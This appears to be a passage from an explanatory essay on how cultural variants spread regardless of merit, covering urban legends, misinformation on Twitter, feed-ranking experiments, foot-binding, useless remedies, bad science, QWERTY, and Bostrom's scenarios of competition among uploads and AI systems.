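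Van de Rijt and the Music Lab researchers disagree about what would have happened if the music experiments had continued. Salganik and Watts thought that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off, while he found that the correction was still under way when the trials ended. A slow correction could look like a steady state. In the example of option A, the inferior option loses its overall majority by the seventh group, but its share takes more than 300 groups to fall to 20 per cent, by which time a real song might well have gone out of fashion.

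Van de Rijt's conclusion applies where people have some sense of what is good, can easily find the less popular options, and are no worse off for choosing them. It doesn't cover a telephone network, which becomes more useful as more people join, or a shop that stocks only bestsellers. It is also less reassuring about things people can't easily judge, such as a medical remedy that doesn't work.

### More disgusting versions of the same story

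We can learn little about accuracy from Music Lab, since a song is neither true nor false. Urban legends, by contrast, are stories that people tell as true. In a 1985 poll, 60 per cent of American parents feared that their children might become victims of strangers who tampered with Halloween sweets. The sociologist Joel Best examined every reported incident since 1958 and found a few minor cuts but mostly hoaxes, some of them by parents hoping to win lawsuits.

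Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, proposed that urban legends spread partly because they arouse an emotion that most people share. To test this with disgust, they drew 12 legends at random from a collection of 76 disgusting ones and prepared three versions of each. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soft drink. In the mild version he notices it before drinking, in the medium version halfway through the bottle, and in the strong version after swallowing pieces of it. Forty-two students read all 12 stories at one of the three levels and rated them.

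| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Willingness to pass the story on | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Belief that it could happen | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Belief that it did happen | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The students were most willing to pass on the strong versions, which they also found the least believable. Readers preferred the strong version to the mild one in 10 of the 12 stories. Even so, the average rating for the strong versions was below the midpoint of the scale.

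This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of different legends, because the plot stayed the same while the disgusting detail changed. But the strong versions were also more surprising, made readers angrier and sadder, and involved more suffering. Heath and colleagues tried to remove these influences by regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Because their regressions include a separate term for every student, and each student saw only one level of disgust, they can't cleanly separate the effect of the level from differences between students. The simple comparison in the table is safer, and it uses about 14 students per group.

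Heath and colleagues had another 63 students rate 112 legends, mostly in their original wording. The students were more willing to pass on a story if it was interesting, surprising, plausible or disgusting, with the other features held constant. Useful information or a moral made no detectable difference. Heath told Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects* that legends spread "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons", which overstates his results. People prefer a believable story, other things being equal, but a disgusting detail can more than make up for lost believability, so an implausible story can spread through something like the genetic hitchhiking described earlier.

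Students' stated choices may differ from what people actually pass on, so the researchers also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites carried each of the 76 stories. They scored the stories on seven disgusting motifs, such as eating something contaminated or touching a rat. Each additional motif raised the chance of a story appearing on one more site by about 20 per cent. Plausibility made no significant difference here. But disgust and all the other ratings together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation between stories. The sites' editors also collected legends to debunk them rather than to pass them on to friends. Every story had at least one disgusting motif, so the researchers couldn't test whether disgusting legends do better than other kinds.

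Emotion also affects how accurately people copy a story. Stubbersfield reports an experiment in which 120 people read and recalled urban legends in chains of three, each working from what the previous person had remembered. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Emotional content can therefore benefit both from people's willingness to retell it, which belongs in the selection term of the Price equation, and from more accurate recall, which belongs in the copying term.

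### True and false stories on Twitter

In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 *cascades* that spread on Twitter (now X) between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original post together with all the retweets that descend from it. About 3 million people posted or retweeted in these cascades. To decide which stories were true, the researchers used the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another at least 95 per cent of the time.

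False stories spread further and faster than true ones. The largest 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After allowing for differences between the posting accounts, such as follower numbers, the researchers estimated that a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Removing accounts that appeared to be automated did not change the result, so bots did not explain it.

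The sample contains only stories that someone thought worth checking, so it leaves out most true news, such as ordinary weather reports and election results, which nobody disputes. The researchers therefore asked three students to judge about 13,000 further cascades that no fact-checker had examined, and found a similar pattern. These were still rumours, so the finding applies to contested claims and not to news in general. Large cascades also do not mean that most people see a lot of falsehood. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019) that 1 per cent of the American voters they followed accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources.

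It is also unclear whether falsehood itself caused the spread. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen, and that replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Writers who don't have to stick to the facts can make a story as surprising as they like. In Sober's terms, there was selection of false stories, but it may have been selection for novelty. If so, an equally novel true story should spread about as well. Testing this would require varying truth and novelty separately, as Heath and colleagues varied disgust.

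The original study also reported that false stories spread in a different pattern, with longer chains of retweets and more people at each step. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, pointed out that large cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. The same method still showed clear differences between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions.

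A small difference in how readily people repost a story can produce a large difference in the size of its cascade. Suppose that each post of a true story leads on average to 0.90 further posts, and each post of a false one to 0.95. The average cascade will then contain 10 posts for the true story and 20 for the false one. The false cascades will also run deeper, even though people pass on both kinds of story in the same way. Juul and Ugander's result therefore doesn't count against a difference in fitness, since the size of a cascade is the number of copies, but it removes most of the reason for thinking that false stories spread by a separate mechanism.

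### Moral and emotional words

In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied the wording rather than the truth of about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "hate". Each additional such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, so a tweet with two would get about 44 per cent more than a similar tweet with none.

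In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) challenged the link between moral-emotional words and retweets. They did not find it consistently in other collections of tweets. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z, and found that counting those letters predicted retweets as well as counting moral-emotional words did. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature of the text will correlate with sharing, because it is linked to the topic, the author or the length of the message.

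Brady and other colleagues responded with a preregistered replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis combining many data sets. They still found a positive association, but it was smaller, and each moral-emotional word went with a little over 10 per cent more sharing. Such wording probably goes with more sharing on average, though not on every topic. It is less certain that the words cause the sharing. People angry about an event may choose such words and also have followers ready to share anything about it. An experiment that gave readers the same message in different wording would test whether the words themselves increase sharing.

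### What a ranking algorithm chooses and what users want

In all these studies of Twitter, the number of retweets depends partly on what the platform shows people. Twitter began to rank posts by algorithm only towards the end of the period that Vosoughi and colleagues covered. Its engagement ranking first shows users the posts they are most likely to like, reply to or repost. Predicted engagement is then the selection criterion for which posts people see and can therefore pass on.

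In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this criterion with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the algorithm's timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

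The study directly tests the gap between selection criterion and value because it records both for the same tweet and the same person. Retweet counts alone don't show whether people value what they share. Comparing users of different platforms would also mix the effect of ranking with differences between the people, whereas this study makes the comparison within each user.

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological timeline, but they rated the algorithm's political tweets about 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of those in the chronological timeline. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents.

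Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users wanted in general, but a bad guide to which political posts they wanted. An angry post may get a reply from someone who wishes they had never seen it, and the algorithm counts that reply in the post's favour. However, most of the anger was already in the accounts that people had chosen to follow, and the algorithm added only ten percentage points.

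The chronological timeline is also biased. It favours accounts that post often and leaves out accounts that users don't follow but might have liked. Users' stated preferences are an imperfect measure of their interests too, as when they give high ratings to an AI system that flatters them. Milli and colleagues examined how the selection of tweets would change if Twitter ranked them by users' stated preferences. The selection contained less anger and hostility but tended to contain more posts that users already agreed with. That could match what users want more closely but be worse for a public that needs to hear opposing arguments.

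### Changing the ranking and waiting for effects

An audit like this shows what an algorithm selects, but not how that selection affects people over weeks or months. To measure those effects, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

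Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, as expected if the usual engagement ranking is good at holding attention. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change. During the 2024 American campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. It moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents down for some users and up for others. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about as much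 in the second. This design isolates the effect of one kind of content, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. It does not show that X's own algorithm had an effect of that size, because the researchers, not X, chose how to reorder the posts.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties or which party people said they supported.

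The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If they are right, finding no effect from turning an algorithm off is weak evidence that it never had one. The users in Meta's experiment had also had an algorithmic feed for years before it began, and what that algorithm showed them may have partly shaped which accounts they followed when the experiment ended.

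## Remedies, customs and research methods in the historical record

The experiments with songs, stories and feeds ran for a few months at most, whereas some customs have lasted for centuries. Defenders of these customs often argue that a practice could not have survived so long unless it did some good, even if nobody can say what. Critics reply that a harmful practice can last just as long for reasons unrelated to merit.

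### The case for hidden merit

The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the argument to whole moral traditions. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he claimed that rules such as respecting property and keeping contracts spread because the groups that followed them grew faster, and displaced other groups or attracted people from them. Nobody designed the rules, and most people who obeyed them did not know what they were for. Hayek concluded that we should be slow to discard a rule merely because we can't see its purpose.

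This is selection between groups, which favours whatever makes a group leave more copies. Hayek accepted this limit and wrote that he did not claim the surviving traditions were necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted. But he thought the present human population could not feed itself without those traditions, so his standard of value was roughly the number of people a society can support. Even by that standard, we can't tell from a group's success which of its many rules contributed to it and which merely spread with it.

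The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a more testable example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. This removes nearly all the poison. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough cyanide would remain to damage the thyroid and nerves over several years. A woman who dropped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so her family is safer if she copies her mother's method without asking why.

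Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa from the sixteenth century onward, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa. Selection can evidently produce a remedy for a slow poison, but this may take longer than several centuries.

Some broader evidence suggests that traditional knowledge helps those who have it. *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research* reports that among the Tsimane', who hunt and garden in the Bolivian Amazon, people who have more of their group's shared knowledge are better nourished and have healthier children. This is only a correlation, and healthy people may find it easier to get about and learn.

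### Edgerton's objection

In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that his colleagues too readily assumed every traditional practice was useful and then looked for a use, which an ingenious observer can nearly always find. He proposed counting a practice as maladaptive if it endangered a population's survival, made so many members discontented that the society might break down, or seriously damaged their health.

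One of Edgerton's main examples was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. In a 2004 paper, Henrich attributed such losses to the population's small size. Pupils usually copy a difficult skill a little worse than their teacher, and a small population produces few people gifted enough to make up the loss. In the Price equation, the harm comes from the copying term, so it can occur even if everyone tries to learn from the best. Some archaeologists dispute this and think giving up fish was a sensible choice. Both sides can tell a plausible story about an extinct custom, which is why Edgerton wanted criteria stated in advance.

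### Why no family could stop binding feet

Chinese foot-binding was harmful by almost any standard, yet it lasted for about a thousand years. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten did not survive. Survivors were crippled and largely housebound. In 1835 the custom affected between 50 and 80 per cent of women, depending on the place. Mothers defended it and bound their daughters' feet, and even families who disliked it conformed.

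Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, suggests that foot-binding began as a way for emperors and rich men to keep their many women faithful, and that lower-ranking families imitated it so their daughters could marry into higher-ranking ones. The evidence for this origin is thin, but his explanation of why the custom lasted is stronger and doesn't depend on it. Once men expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, a family that didn't bind its daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried. All families might have preferred that the custom end, but none could end it alone. Mackie compares this to driving on the left in a country where it would be better to drive on the right.

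An invented example shows how a custom like footbinding can end. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves, and a share *x* of them have given up binding and will accept brides with natural feet. Leaving a daughter's feet unbound is worth 10*x* to her family, since her marriage prospects depend on how many families would accept her. Binding is worth 5 + 2*x*, because bound feet are more of a distinction when fewer girls have them.

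1. If everyone binds, binding is worth 5 and natural feet are worth nothing, so nobody changes.
2. If 50 families give up binding together, natural feet are worth 5 to each of them, and they are no worse off than before.
3. Each of the 50 would still do slightly better by going back, because binding is now worth 6. They need some way to hold one another to the agreement.
4. Once 63 families have changed, natural feet are worth more than binding, and the others have a reason to follow.
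5. If a campaign convinces everyone that binding does more harm than they thought, so that its value falls to 3 + 2*x*, the turning point falls to 38 families. The 50 who have already agreed are then enough.

Reformers in China did something much like this. Missionaries founded a society in 1874 whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for the girls whom the first would have left without any. The pledge was public, so breaking it damaged a family's honour. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, one of which eventually had 300,000 members, and they publicised the harms of binding and the fact that the rest of the world did without it. Earlier imperial bans, in 1665 and 1847, had failed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district, Mackie reports a fall from 99 per cent bound in 1889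 to 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919. (These figures must refer to girls, since older women's feet stayed deformed.)

The speed of the change suggests that most families had not valued binding for its own sake. But Mackie acknowledges a rival explanation from the anthropologist Hill Gates, whose elderly rural respondents almost never remembered hearing propaganda against it. Gates found that binding was more common where girls could do useful work sitting down, such as spinning and weaving, and argued that it declined when factory cloth made that work unprofitable. If she is right, binding harmed the girl but benefited her household, and it was selected for that benefit. Mackie thinks the two accounts are compatible. Families may have weighed a daughter's labour against her marriage prospects, and a change in either could bring a district closer to the turning point.

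Mackie also predicted that pledges could end female genital cutting in Africa, and later learned that villagers in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing of his theory. However, *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (Efferson et al., 2015) found that the share of girls who had been cut varied smoothly across 45 communities in Sudan. If families had simply been matching their neighbours, nearly all or almost none in each community should have followed the custom. The mechanism is sound in theory and fits much of what happened in China, but we can't assume that it sustains every harmful custom.

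### How a useless remedy can outcompete a cure

In *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) show mathematically why useless remedies might persist, even though a sick person can usually give one up without consulting others. Their model makes four main assumptions.

1. A sick person who uses a remedy displays it to others, who take it up at a constant rate. They copy what they see without judging how well it works, because they can't easily tell whether the user had the same illness or would have recovered anyway.
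2. The remedy adds to the natural rate of recovery, leaves it unchanged or reduces it.
3. Users judge the remedy by their own progress, so they are more likely to give it up if they recover slowly.
4. In the simplest version, people fall ill only once and stop displaying the remedy when they recover.

The fitness of a remedy is the average number of converts each user makes. This is the number of converts per year of illness, multiplied by the average time that a user stays both ill and loyal to the remedy:

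fitness = b/(R + q + m)

where *b* is the rate of making converts, *R* is the rate of recovery with the remedy, *q* is the rate of giving it up and *m* is the death rate. A better remedy raises *R*, which shortens the display, but it also lowers *q*, which lengthens it. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

The table uses rates close to the study's own. Sick users make 12 converts a year, untreated illness lasts two months on average (*R* = 6), and *q* is 40e^(−R/2), so people abandon a remedy very quickly if they aren't getting better. In the fourth column, users who have recovered still make one convert a year. In the last column, users display the remedy only when ill, but they fall ill again an average of six months after recovering.

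| Effect of the remedy | *R* | Converts, one illness | Converts, display continues after recovery | Converts, illness returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Halves the recovery rate | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| None | 6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 12 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 15.5 |

In the simplest version, the useless remedy spreads best. The cure averages slightly fewer than one convert per user, so it dies out. If users are more loyal, perhaps out of respect for tradition, even a harmful remedy can spread best. With 10 instead of 40 in the formula for *q*, the remedy that halves the recovery rate averages 2.3 converts per user, compared with 1.8 for the useless one.

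The result reverses if people keep recommending a remedy after it has cured them, because they then have years to make converts. It also reverses if the illness keeps coming back, since those who trust an effective remedy display it again each time. An effective remedy also does better if few people recover without help and those who don't improve soon try something else. Preventing illness is less helpful to a remedy's spread than curing it, because users who stay well have fewer occasions to display it. If observers could reliably see which remedies worked, only effective ones would spread.

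Tanaka and colleagues did not fit the model to records of how any particular remedy spread. They point out that Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3 per cent of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, but some of those failed on safety rather than effectiveness, and the figure doesn't show why people used them. Ineffective remedies can also spread in other ways. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) proposes that people who did badly on a treatment are less inclined to talk about it, so listeners hear too many success stories. The model of Tanaka and colleagues does not include conversation.

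### Why so many cultures let blood

Bloodletting was a standard treatment in Europe for about two thousand years, although it weakens most patients and helps in only a few rare conditions. Historians have often attributed its success to the authority of ancient physicians such as Galen. Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier (2015), in *Universal Cognitive Mechanisms Explain the Cultural Success of Bloodletting*, tested this explanation against anthropological records from around the world. They found that many unrelated cultures practised bloodletting, for different complaints and in different ways. Galen's prestige can't explain its use by peoples who had never heard of him, and a treatment that worked would probably have been used more consistently.

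The researchers then had Americans retell stories in chains, as in the experiment with urban legends. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments, and the versions that survived best were also the most common worldwide. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut turned into one about bloodletting as a cure in some chains. Copying errors can therefore push stories towards an idea that people find natural, such as letting something bad out of the body, and can recreate a practice that had disappeared.

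The experiments are better at explaining why people remember the idea of bloodletting than why patients agreed to it, because retelling a story is much easier than letting someone open a vein. An idea's intuitive appeal can also work against a good treatment. *Talk by Helena Miton* contrasts bloodletting with vaccination, which is effective but meets hostile reactions that Miton attributes to several cognitive mechanisms.

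### The natural selection of bad science

Scientists have better ways than patients to find out whether something works, but they too copy methods from people who have succeeded. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that if success means publishing many papers, poor methods will spread without anyone cheating. Students learn methods from their supervisors, and the students of productive supervisors are more likely to get laboratories of their own. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, a French research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

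Their computer model contains 100 laboratories. Each has a level of *power*, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and a level of *effort* between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows research. One hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept all positive results from new studies and no negative ones. At the end of each round, an old laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with occasional small changes.

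If power stays at 0.8, a laboratory with effort *e* starts a study in a given round with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀*e*, and its false-positive rate is 0.8/(1 + 0.2*e*). The model's laboratories begin with an effort of 75. At that effort, a laboratory would carry out 625 studies in 1,000 rounds and publish about 50 true findings and 28 false ones. With an effort of 1, it would carry out 1,000 studies and publish 80 true findings and 600 false ones. The low-effort laboratory makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them from the false ones. Because it publishes nearly nine times as many papers, its methods spread, and in the simulations effort fell almost to its minimum.

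*Replication*, the repeating of published studies, slowed the decline in effort but did not prevent it. Smaldino and McElreath made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for a new finding, and in some simulations half of all studies were replications. Careless laboratories often did worse on average than careful ones, but a few escaped detection and were the most productive of all. These lucky few mattered more than the average because the model lets only the best laboratory in each sample reproduce.

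One of the paper's results later failed to replicate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the program from its written description and found a coding error that had stopped the laboratories from acting on their inherited tendency to replicate. With the error corrected, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies before falling again. It rose because a replication always earned half a point, while a careful new study had only a 12.5 per cent chance of earning a full point. It fell once effort had dropped far enough to raise that chance to as much as 68 per cent, because new studies then earned more points on average. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in their *Correction*, acknowledged the error but maintained that their conclusions still held, since effort collapsed in both versions.

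Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite repeated and widely cited appeals for larger samples. This lack of improvement fits the theory that something rewards small studies, but the model predicts that methods get worse, and these figures show them staying equally poor. The figures also don't show that laboratories that ran low-powered studies trained more successors, so ignorance or lack of money could also explain the low power.

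### Whether preregistration changed the outcome

Many researchers now preregister their hypotheses and analysis plans. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, so a positive result no longer improves the study's chance of being selected for publication.

Registered reports contain far more negative results than standard papers. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96 per cent of standard psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. In a study by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021), 353 researchers rated registered reports much higher than comparable ordinary papers for rigour and about the same for creativity.

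The evidence for preregistration alone is mixed. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became compulsory, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit; afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but no fewer positive results. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 16,000 statistical tests in economics and found that preregistration reduced signs of selective reporting only when the researchers had also written a detailed plan of analysis. A vague plan leaves researchers free to choose whichever analysis gives a publishable result.

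A paper by John Protzko and colleagues (2023) seemed to show that rigorous methods, including preregistration, made new findings highly replicable. The journal retracted it in 2024, partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind that claim. For *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis*, Paul Bogdan (2025) examined some 240,000 psychology papers and found that samples had grown and that fewer significant results barely passed the usual threshold. That suggests methods have improved since 2011, when Smaldino and McElreath's data end, but many reforms happened at once and his study can't separate their effects.

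None of these studies examined whether careful laboratories now train more of the next generation of researchers. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) reports a later version of the model, in which publishing negative results reduced false findings in the literature but did less to improve the methods that laboratories passed on. Methods improved more reliably when funders also drew lots among proposals that met a standard of rigour, so that resources no longer depended on the number of papers.

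### The keyboard that may not be inferior

A theory of how inferior variants can survive makes it easy to assume that a particular survivor is inferior. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) explains in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, arranged the keys to stop the typebars of his early machine from jamming. By the 1890s, newer designs had removed most of the need for this arrangement, but the industry still standardised on QWERTY.

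David gives three reasons why a small early lead could decide which keyboard became standard. Typists and machines had to match, so employers bought the keyboard that most typists knew, and typists learned the one that most employers had. Each new user made the system cheaper for the next. And manufacturers could change their keys more easily than trained typists could relearn them. At the start of the 1880s, probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States.

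He concluded that competition had settled on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy tests from the 1940s of a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. Retraining typists on it supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, they identified serious flaws in the Navy study, which Dvorak seems to have helped supervise.

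Earle Strong's government study in the 1950s used a better design. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong retrained a group of typists on the Dvorak keyboard until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then gave them further training alongside equally able typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters allege that this study was also flawed, and that Liebowitz and Margolis left out unfavourable facts about Strong.

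Even a perfect version of Strong's test would compare experienced typists, whose old habits may interfere with the new layout. It would help an office decide whether to switch. To find out which layout is better in itself, researchers would have to assign beginners at random and follow them for years, recording strain and errors as well as speed. Neither test would show that the market chose badly in the 1890s, because Dvorak's keyboard did not exist then. The rival at the time was the "Ideal" layout, which had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, and David cites no trial comparing it with QWERTY.

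Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about the keyboard, because those who call it inferior bear the burden of proof. But their evidence does not refute David's mechanism, which could preserve a good standard as easily as a bad one. Railways are an example that doesn't depend on typing tests. *Path Dependence* reports that new lines have nearly always used the gauge of the lines they connect with, even when their engineers preferred another.

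### When survival is good evidence

A practice's survival is the strongest evidence that it works when the people who choose it soon see and bear its effects. Tanaka and colleagues think this is why ways of getting food are less controversial than medical treatments. A fisherman whose trap catches nothing knows by evening and goes hungry. Neighbours can also see how many fish a trap has caught far more easily than they can tell whether a herb cured a cough.

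Each condition matters separately. Foot-binding caused immediate and obvious pain, but the girl felt it while her parents made the choice, under pressure from what other families were doing. A scientist who publishes a false finding gets the credit at once, while other people waste years trying to build on it. Even when all the conditions hold, survival is evidence only about what the choosers gain. A net that catches more fish will spread quickly through a village even if it will eventually empty the lake.

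A cook who leaves cassava bitter finds out at the next meal, but the nerve damage that poorly processed cassava can cause appears only after years, when there are many other things to blame. Peoples of the Amazon developed a method that prevents both, so customs can contain knowledge that no individual has. But a custom aimed at such a distant harm could also be useless, and the people who follow it would have almost no way to tell.

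## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

Most of the selection among AI systems that worries people has yet to happen, so researchers can't trace it the way they can trace how foot-binding ended or how QWERTY became standard. Both sides therefore argue largely by analogy with farm animals, crops, viruses and older technologies. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict catastrophe for a formal model instead, and Harris's theory of self-designing AIs is one.

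### Bostrom's doubts about progress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the problem in general terms in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, life has advanced from simple replicators to conscious minds, and then to modern medicine and prosperity, so we can trust further biological or technological evolution to go well.

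One of his objections is that we would find a record of success whatever the odds had been. Suppose that life dies out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins. Anyone who wonders how evolution has gone must live on one of the other planets. They would find the same record if life nearly always flourished, so they can't tell from the record which is true. The argument works only if the universe has enough planets for somebody to exist in either case. Some philosophers reject it because they think that our existence is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. It also applies only to advances without which nobody would be here to ask. People could have asked the question in 1800, so the argument does not explain away the rise in life expectancy since then.

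Bostrom's other objection is that even a real trend can end. He describes two ways evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent things while everything we value disappears.

In Bostrom's first scenario, people become able to run detailed copies of human brains on computers. These "uploads" find it cheaper to buy abilities than to keep them. They hire one firm to do their arithmetic, another to put their thoughts into words, and a third to make their personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. In the end there may be only specialised modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Such a society would be rich, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom judges outcomes by the welfare of conscious beings, and he thinks a mind made of silicon could matter as much as ours, so he does not object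 to machines replacing humans as such.

In the second scenario, the workers are conscious, but their lives consist of dull and unrelenting work. Humour, friendship, art and sport helped our ancestors leave descendants but may not continue to do so.

These activities survive today partly because people do not try to maximise their offspring. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, and hardly anyone does. Human reproduction is also slow, so for two centuries economies have grown faster than populations, and average incomes have risen. An upload or an AI could copy itself almost at once. If a population doubled every day, one individual would become a billion in a month, and no economy could keep up. Income per head would fall until the inhabitants could barely afford another copy. Those with no taste for poetry would then have an advantage, because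 they would not spend any of their income on it.

Play and art might last as displays that prove an individual's quality, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploaded minds would not need. Uploaded minds might also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them.

Bostrom offers the scenarios as possibilities, and thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to them by default. The first scenario depends on whether unconscious modules would outperform whole minds, which nobody knows. Bostrom admits that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly human-sized.

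### Why Bostrom wants a single authority

If the default course is bad, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to prevent harmful variants from arising, but minds change as they learn and combine, and some people alive now would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. The other is to change what makes a variant fit, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising conscious minds. He thinks only a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep this up for long. A singleton might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

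Without a singleton, selection would resume between rival powers. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One protects a good life for its inhabitants and grows at 4 per cent a year, while the other pursues output alone and grows at 5 per cent. After a century the first country is 50 times as rich as it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 28 per cent. After five centuries its share is below 1 per cent.

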